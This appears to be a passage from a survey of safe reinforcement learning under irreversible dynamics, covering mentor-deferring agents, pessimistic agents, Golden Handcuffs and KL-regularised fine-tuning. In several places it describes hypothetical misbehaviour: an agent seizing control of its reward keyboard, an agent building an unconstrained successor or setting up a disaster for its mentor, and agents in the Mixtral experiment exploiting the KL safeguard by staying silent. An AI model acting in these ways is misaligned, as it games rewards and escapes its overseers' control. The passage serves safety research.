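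*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) objects to guarantees of this kind, including those in Cohen's work and asymptotic optimality itself. It illustrates the objection with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". As in Hutter's example of the first actions α and β, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. An agent that chooses Hell still counts as successful under these guarantees.

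Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state. If $s^m_t$ is the mentor's state at step $t$, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the agent's state and action, the agent's regret over $T$ steps is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(s^m_t, \pi^m(s^m_t)\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the regret is $T-1$. No learner can keep this regret low unaided, but an agent with a mentor can ask before making its first choice.

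### An adviser who avoids every trap

Kosoy (2019) had already proved a guarantee of this stricter kind in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, for environments with finitely many states and actions. Kosoy assumes that the adviser never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state the adviser has at least a small fixed chance of taking an optimal action. The agent then approaches the best possible performance, measured from the first step, even if the adviser's performance is mediocre.

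The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both an environment and an adviser who is safe in it. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. As in Thompson sampling, it regularly draws one hypothesis and plans for it. It takes a planned action itself if the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it delegates the choice to the adviser and learns from the result.

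Each hypothesis links the adviser to the environment, so the agent treats the adviser's avoidance of an action as a warning. The agent won't drive over the stairs while it still takes seriously a hypothesis under which the adviser would never do so. Cohen and colleagues describe Kosoy's agent as taking an action in a state only after it has seen the mentor take that action there. The algorithm is more flexible, because evidence from elsewhere can rule out every hypothesis under which the action would be forbidden.

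With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the agent looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. For large enough $\gamma$, the bound on total regret grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$ and the number of delegations as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Making the horizon 100 times longer makes the regret bound about 32 times as large and the number of delegations about three times as large. The constants depend on the number of hypotheses, and Plaut and colleagues note that Bayesian updating is impractical without strong assumptions, such as a finite list of hypotheses. They also note that an agent with finitely many states can eventually ask about every state, but a real agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice.

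### Learning from similar situations

To handle infinitely many states, Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. If the mentor considers an action right in one state, it should be nearly as good in a similar state. When $\mu_t(s,a)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe by taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$, the assumption is

$$\left|\mu_t\big(s, \pi^m(s)\big) - \mu_t\big(s, \pi^m(s')\big)\right| \le L\,\lVert s - s'\rVert$$

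for some constant $L$. The cost of borrowing the mentor's action from state $s'$ is at most proportional to the distance between the two states. Their example is a pair of X-rays showing spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which would normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the description of the states would have to place the two spots far apart.

Besides similarity and a safe mentor, the agent needs the mentor's behaviour to be learnable. This means roughly that the behaviour follows a rule from a known class simple enough for a learner to predict it after few mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that without learnability, an algorithm must in the worst case keep asking at a constant rate or it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is certain to avoid one.

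The 2025 algorithm combines the two assumptions. In each state, it predicts what the mentor would do. It then finds the most similar earlier state where it asked for help because the state was unfamiliar and the mentor took that action. If the distance between the two states is above a threshold, it asks the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise it takes the predicted action, though it occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. A wrong prediction in a familiar state does little harm, because the mentor took the same action in an almost identical state.

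Suppose a single number describes each state and the agent will run for 10,000 steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 10 wrong predictions, and the distance threshold is 0.01. The agent's total chance of a catastrophe then exceeds the mentor's by about 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Since a catastrophe could ruin all 10,000 steps, the regret is about 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000. As runs get longer, the threshold shrinks faster than the number of wrong predictions grows, so the average regret per step goes to 0.

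In general, when $n$ numbers describe each state, both the regret and the number of queries grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

This is sublinear, so the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often, even though some errors are irreversible. Plaut and colleagues believe theirs is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states. But the improvement is extremely slow when states are complicated. Ignoring constants again, the agent needs 10,000 steps to reduce its rate of asking to one in ten if $n = 1$, and $10^{22}$ steps if $n = 10$.

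The method also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, which Plaut and colleagues call a major open problem. It assumes that the agent can observe the state completely. Because the algorithm learns only from the mentor's answers and never uses rewards, it cannot discover a better policy than the mentor's. Mentee and Kosoy's agent can surpass their mentors, but they need beliefs about whole environments to do so.

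### When a restart removes the danger

Many reinforcement learners train in episodes, returning to the starting state after each one, so no trap can hold them beyond the current episode. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed to do well in sufficiently general classes of environments under episodic training eventually enter every trap they encounter. In a simulator, this uses only computing time. An agent can crash a simulated spacecraft a thousand times while learning to fly, and the crashes may teach it what to avoid.

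A restart helps only if it undoes the damage. Resetting a robot arm's software doesn't repair what the arm has broken in a real workshop. Kosoy gives surgery, rescue work and the control of expensive machinery as examples of tasks where fatal errors during training are unacceptable when no simulation is accurate enough to train in.

The theorem about destruction therefore matters most for systems that keep learning by trial and error after deployment. A program that stops learning before deployment no longer needs to experiment, although any randomness left in its choices can still lead it to dangerous actions. It can also fail in situations that its training did not cover. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet such situations, and that models often behave unpredictably in them.

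Plaut and colleagues recommend asking for help at that point, especially in jobs where a person is already present, such as a doctor overseeing an AI surgeon or a backup driver in an autonomous car. In their model, the mentor's answer always arrives before the agent has to act. An AI surgeon can often pause to wait for an answer, but a car approaching an obstacle at speed may have no time to ask. They also acknowledge that a mentor may not always be available, and suggest future work on learning cautiously without one.

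## Making the agent pessimistic about anything new

Mentee leaves exploration to its mentor, but nothing restrains it when it acts on its own beliefs. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that judges each plan by the worst result it considers plausible. This makes it reluctant to do anything whose consequences it has never seen.

The design was developed in parallel with the theorem about destruction, not in response to it. Michael Cohen described it in a forum post of the same title in February 2020, four months before the theorem appeared, and the paper followed in June, within days of the theorem's first version. Cohen and Hutter cite the theorem to explain why they could not aim for asymptotic optimality, the only stronger performance guarantee known for general environments.

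### The worst plausible case

The agent has beliefs about a list of world-models, each of which is a complete account of how the environment might respond. It ranks them by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among the models it has kept:

$$\pi^{\beta}_t = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

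Here $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t$ is the set of models kept at step $t$. An agent with β = 0.95 is "95 per cent pessimistic".

In an example with invented numbers, a robot vacuum cleaner has only ever driven around upstairs. Its three world-models differ only in what happens if it goes over the edge of the staircase.

| World-model | Probability | Value of staying upstairs | Value of going over the edge |
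|---|---|---|---|
| Soft landing, very dusty floor | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Soft landing, slightly dusty floor | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The fall breaks the robot | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that maximises expected reward, as Mentee does when it isn't deferring, values the drop at 0.54 + 0.18 + 0 = 0.72 and goes over the edge. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.8 does the same, because the first two models have a combined probability of 0.9 and the worse of them still predicts a reward of 0.6. With β = 0.95, the agent must also consider the third model. The worst case for the drop is then 0, so the robot stays upstairs. Nothing it observes there is evidence about the fall, so the third model's probability doesn't change and the robot continues to avoid the edge.

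### Deferring to the mentor

Since pessimism discourages exploration, the agent needs a mentor to show it new things. At each step it draws one world-model and one possible mentor policy at random from its beliefs, and calculates the value $X$ of following that policy in that world. It compares this with $Y$, the worst-case value of its own best policy. It defers if

$$X > Y + Z,$$

where $Z$ is a random positive number, for example one spread evenly between 0 and 2. In the vacuum cleaner's case, with β = 0.95, $Y$ is 0.5. If $X$ turns out to be 0.7, the robot defers with probability 0.1, the chance that $Z$ is below 0.2.

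The agent also defers whenever $Y = 0$, which means that every plan open to it might be worthless. The designers must keep all real rewards above some fixed positive level, so that this happens only finitely often. (If there is no mentor to ask, an agent might do nothing instead, an option that Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies for unfamiliar inputs.)

Like Mentee, the agent is guaranteed to match the mentor's value in the long run and to defer less and less, as long as the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities it considers. Pessimism doesn't prevent this, because every world-model that remains in the set must come to predict accurately the results of what the agent keeps doing. The agent's worst-case estimate for familiar behaviour therefore approaches the true value, while its estimate for untried behaviour can stay low.

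The agent can also do better than its mentor. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, "heads" gives a reward of 1 and "tails" gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin. The long-run share of heads stays above one half, however pessimistic the agent is.

### Events that have never happened

The main safety result concerns any event $E$ that a program can recognise from the history up to and including the latest action. For events that are easy enough to recognise,

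$$P(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

In other words, either the mentor causes $E$ first or $E$ probably never happens. Here, $w(\mu)$ is the probability the agent initially assigns to the true environment.

To explain $c_E$, Cohen and Hutter use a copy of the true environment, as in the proof of the Try Everything Lemma. This copy behaves exactly like the original until $E$ happens, and then gives reward 0 forever. The agent initially considers the copy $c_E$ times as probable as the original. Both make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so this ratio doesn't change before then. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the copy in its set, any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore takes another action, or defers if every action has a worst case of 0. An asymptotically optimal agent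 would have to try $E$, because the reward might be 1 forever afterwards.

The theorem covers an event $E$ only if the copy is one of the agent's world-models. The agent considers every world-model that a program can run within chosen limits of time and memory, so a check for $E$ has to fit within those limits too. Designers therefore need an upper bound on how hard the event is to recognise, but they don't need to define it. Cohen's example in the forum post is the event "Everyone is probably about to be dead."

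The theorem can require a very high β. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and $c_E$ is 0.001, the agent needs β = 0.9999999 to reduce the guaranteed risk to 1 per cent. With β = 0.95, the bound is useless. A long initial period under the mentor's control raises the probability the agent assigns to the true environment, and if that probability reaches 0.5, β = 0.999995 is enough. More complicated events have a smaller $c_E$ and need a higher β.

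The protection also ends for any event that has happened even once. If a pilot acting as mentor lands on a motorway in an emergency, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid landing on motorways. It still covers the narrower event of landing on a motorway with both engines working, but this event is more complicated and may need a higher β.

Another weakness is that the theorem covers only the action that completes the event. Suppose an observer of the coin-flip example wants to know whether the choices come from a fair coin or a slightly biased one. The observer would probably never become 99 per cent sure of a bias if the mentor made every choice, but will with probability 1 if the agent is involved. The two theorems imply that, when β is close enough to 1, the mentor probably makes the choice that finally convinces the observer, though the agent's earlier choices made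 this possible. Similarly, the agent could prepare a disaster that the mentor unknowingly completes. Cohen points out that taking an action that will eventually cause $E$ is itself an event, so the theorem can cover it. But this event may be much harder to recognise than $E$, and then the agent would need a larger class of world-models.

### What a high β costs

As β rises, the agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and Cohen expected it to become less likely to outperform a human. He did not know how useful it would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. Rohin Shah, who also summarised this paper for the *Alignment Newsletter*, said such an agent might always defer. He doubted that any method that ignores what people value could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques.

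Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful. They argue that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent can act on any pattern that a reasonable observer would be more than 99 per cent confident in, and that people very often miss such patterns. This is plausible, but 99 per cent is far less pessimistic than the 0.9999999 used in the calculation above.

Cohen thinks that stopping an agent from seizing control of its reward would take a much lower level of pessimism, β, than the theorem requires for a strong guarantee against everyone's death. Suppose the agent has two hypotheses, one that its reward depends on how satisfied the operators are and another that it depends on which keys someone presses on a particular keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might find it worthwhile to take over the keyboard and see what happens. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses expects little reward from this plan, because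 it would make the operators unhappy, and under the first hypothesis that means low reward. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument as motivation and have not proved it.

No computer could run the agent with a rich class of world-models. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a working program that also maximises its worst-case expected value over a set of hypotheses. It had lower worst-case regret than classical learners, but only in small problems without states. Such problems contain no traps, so they can't show whether the method avoids irreversible harm.

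### Golden Handcuffs

The destruction theorem is part of the motivation for the Golden Handcuffs agent, a 2026 design. This agent maximises expected reward in the usual Bayesian way rather than planning for the worst case, but it falsely believes that rewards could be as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number that the designers choose, when real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it therefore believes it has a lot to lose by trying anything new.

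The agent yields to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect falls to −1 or below. With $L$ = 1,000, a plan that has a 0.2 per cent chance of leading to −1,000 forever, and otherwise earns the maximum of 1, is worth 0.998 − 2 = −1.002. The agent can follow a familiar plan instead if one is available, but a mentor takes over if every plan looks this bad.

The agent also explores by handing control to a randomly chosen mentor for a while. It starts such a period at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, which is one in ten at step 1,000 and one in a hundred at step 1,000,000.

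This exploration leads to a performance guarantee with a definite rate, which neither Mentee nor the 2020 pessimistic agent has. Choose any small margin $\varepsilon$, and count the steps among the first $T$ at which the best mentor's value exceeds the agent's by at least $\varepsilon$. The expected count grows more slowly than

$$T^{2/3+\varepsilon}.$$

Ignoring constants and the small extra $\varepsilon$, this is about 10,000 of the first million steps, or 1 per cent, and about a million of the first billion, or 0.1 per cent. This is sublinear regret but, unlike the regret that Plaut and colleagues bound, it doesn't count harm the agent has already done.

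The safety guarantee depends on $K(E)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell whether an event $E$ has just occurred. If

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

then the agent never triggers $E$ on its own initiative until one of the mentors has done so. The constant $C$ depends on the programming language but not on the event. Unlike the 2020 theorem, this guarantee has no probability of failure. It can also outlast the first precedent. If $L$ is 1,000 times the required minimum, for example, the agent can't trigger the event until it has already happened about three dozen times.

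The required $L$ doubles with every extra bit in the event's description. Leaving $C$ aside, an event with a 10-bit description needs $L$ = 1,024, one with 20 bits needs about a million, and one with 40 bits needs about a trillion. For 100 bits, roughly the length of a 13-character program, $L$ must be about $10^{30}$. A program that could recognise a real catastrophe from a robot's camera images would surely be far longer.

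A larger $L$ also makes the agent give up control more readily. Over its whole life, the expected number of steps on which it yields for safety is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma$ = 0.9 and $w(\mu)$ = 0.01, this limit is about 46,000 steps for $L$ = 1,000. For $L$ = $2^{40}$, it is about $5\times10^{13}$, or 1.6 million years at one step per second. The real number may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

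No program can compute the agent's decisions exactly. Restricting the agent to events that a program can check quickly, as in the 2020 design, would make its decisions computable, but still very slow to compute. Nobody has tested whether a practical version could be both safe and useful.

The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad. If an outcome requires more skill than any mentor has, the agent may never reach it. More adventurous mentors could help, but only if people can establish that those mentors are safe. This could be difficult, because each mentor takes over in situations that the agent and the other mentors have created.

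The agent might also build a successor that lacks the false belief about losses. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Companies can't build any of these agents, but they use a related safeguard when they train language models. A model first learns to predict human text. Reinforcement learning then trains this base model to earn reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its original predictions. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the new model's probability for an output divided by the base model's. The penalty is large when the new model gives a high probability to something the base model gives almost none.

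*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) showed that this safeguard can fail because the base model only approximates the people it imitates. For example, the base model might give a probability of 1 per cent to an action that a person would never take, because it was trained on too little data to rule the action out. An agent that takes the action 1 per cent of the time is then at distance zero from the base model but at infinite distance from the person.

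Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable account of how people behave. When something unprecedented happens, an agent can switch to a policy with nearly maximal reward while adding only a limited amount of KL divergence from the imitator. The limit depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the reward function and the event, not on how safely the people behaved.

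The proof again relies on copies. For every account of human behaviour, there is another that agrees with it until the unprecedented event and then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. The earlier data can't count against this second account, so the imitator still gives it some probability, which the agent can exploit. More data helps only because fewer simple events remain unprecedented as time passes. The complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the safe limit on KL divergence rises extremely slowly.

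Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. They trained agents to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the unmodified base model played the student. An agent received more reward when another program rated the student's replies as more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Each agent had a KL divergence budget of either 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation. With 10 nats, an agent can guarantee an outcome that has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the base model.

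The agents learned to have the teacher say nothing. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but after a few empty turns the base model predicted more of them, so continuing used very little. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more rewarded turns into the conversation. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat agent's about 89 per cent of the time, and over the 10-nat agent's about 85 per cent of the time.

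It seems unlikely that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. So the agents had probably moved further from the people who produced the training data than from the base model. This supports the claim that an agent can exploit an imitator's reluctance to rule out simple behaviour. The experiment doesn't test the claim that strategies for nearly maximal reward are generally simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment also wasn't dangerous, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator.

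The proposed remedy is to keep the agent close to a pessimistic imitator, a rule Cohen and colleagues sum up as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible account of the person gives it. If three such accounts give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0, and an agent with a finite KL budget can't take it. When the accounts disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. As long as the true account is among those considered, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the person.

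Nobody knows how to build such an imitator for a large language model. Training several models and taking the lowest probability might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities.

### Tasks beyond the mentor's ability

In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan stops working once someone wants an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another replied that an AI able to generalise from past rewards to a new situation could probably also work out what normal behaviour would be there. The first commenter thought that rewards generalise further than normal behaviour does, because people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought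 of the steps that led to it.

The objection applies to all the designs in this section, but more strongly to some than to others. The coin-flip example shows that a pessimistic agent can combine familiar actions better than its mentor does, which may be enough to play chess well. But a cure for malaria might require an experiment that no mentor has tried. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method could limit what a superhuman system achieves, and they aim for somewhat superhuman performance without catastrophe. Their agent could ask for help before an unfamiliar experiment, but the person it asks may not know whether the experiment is safe either.
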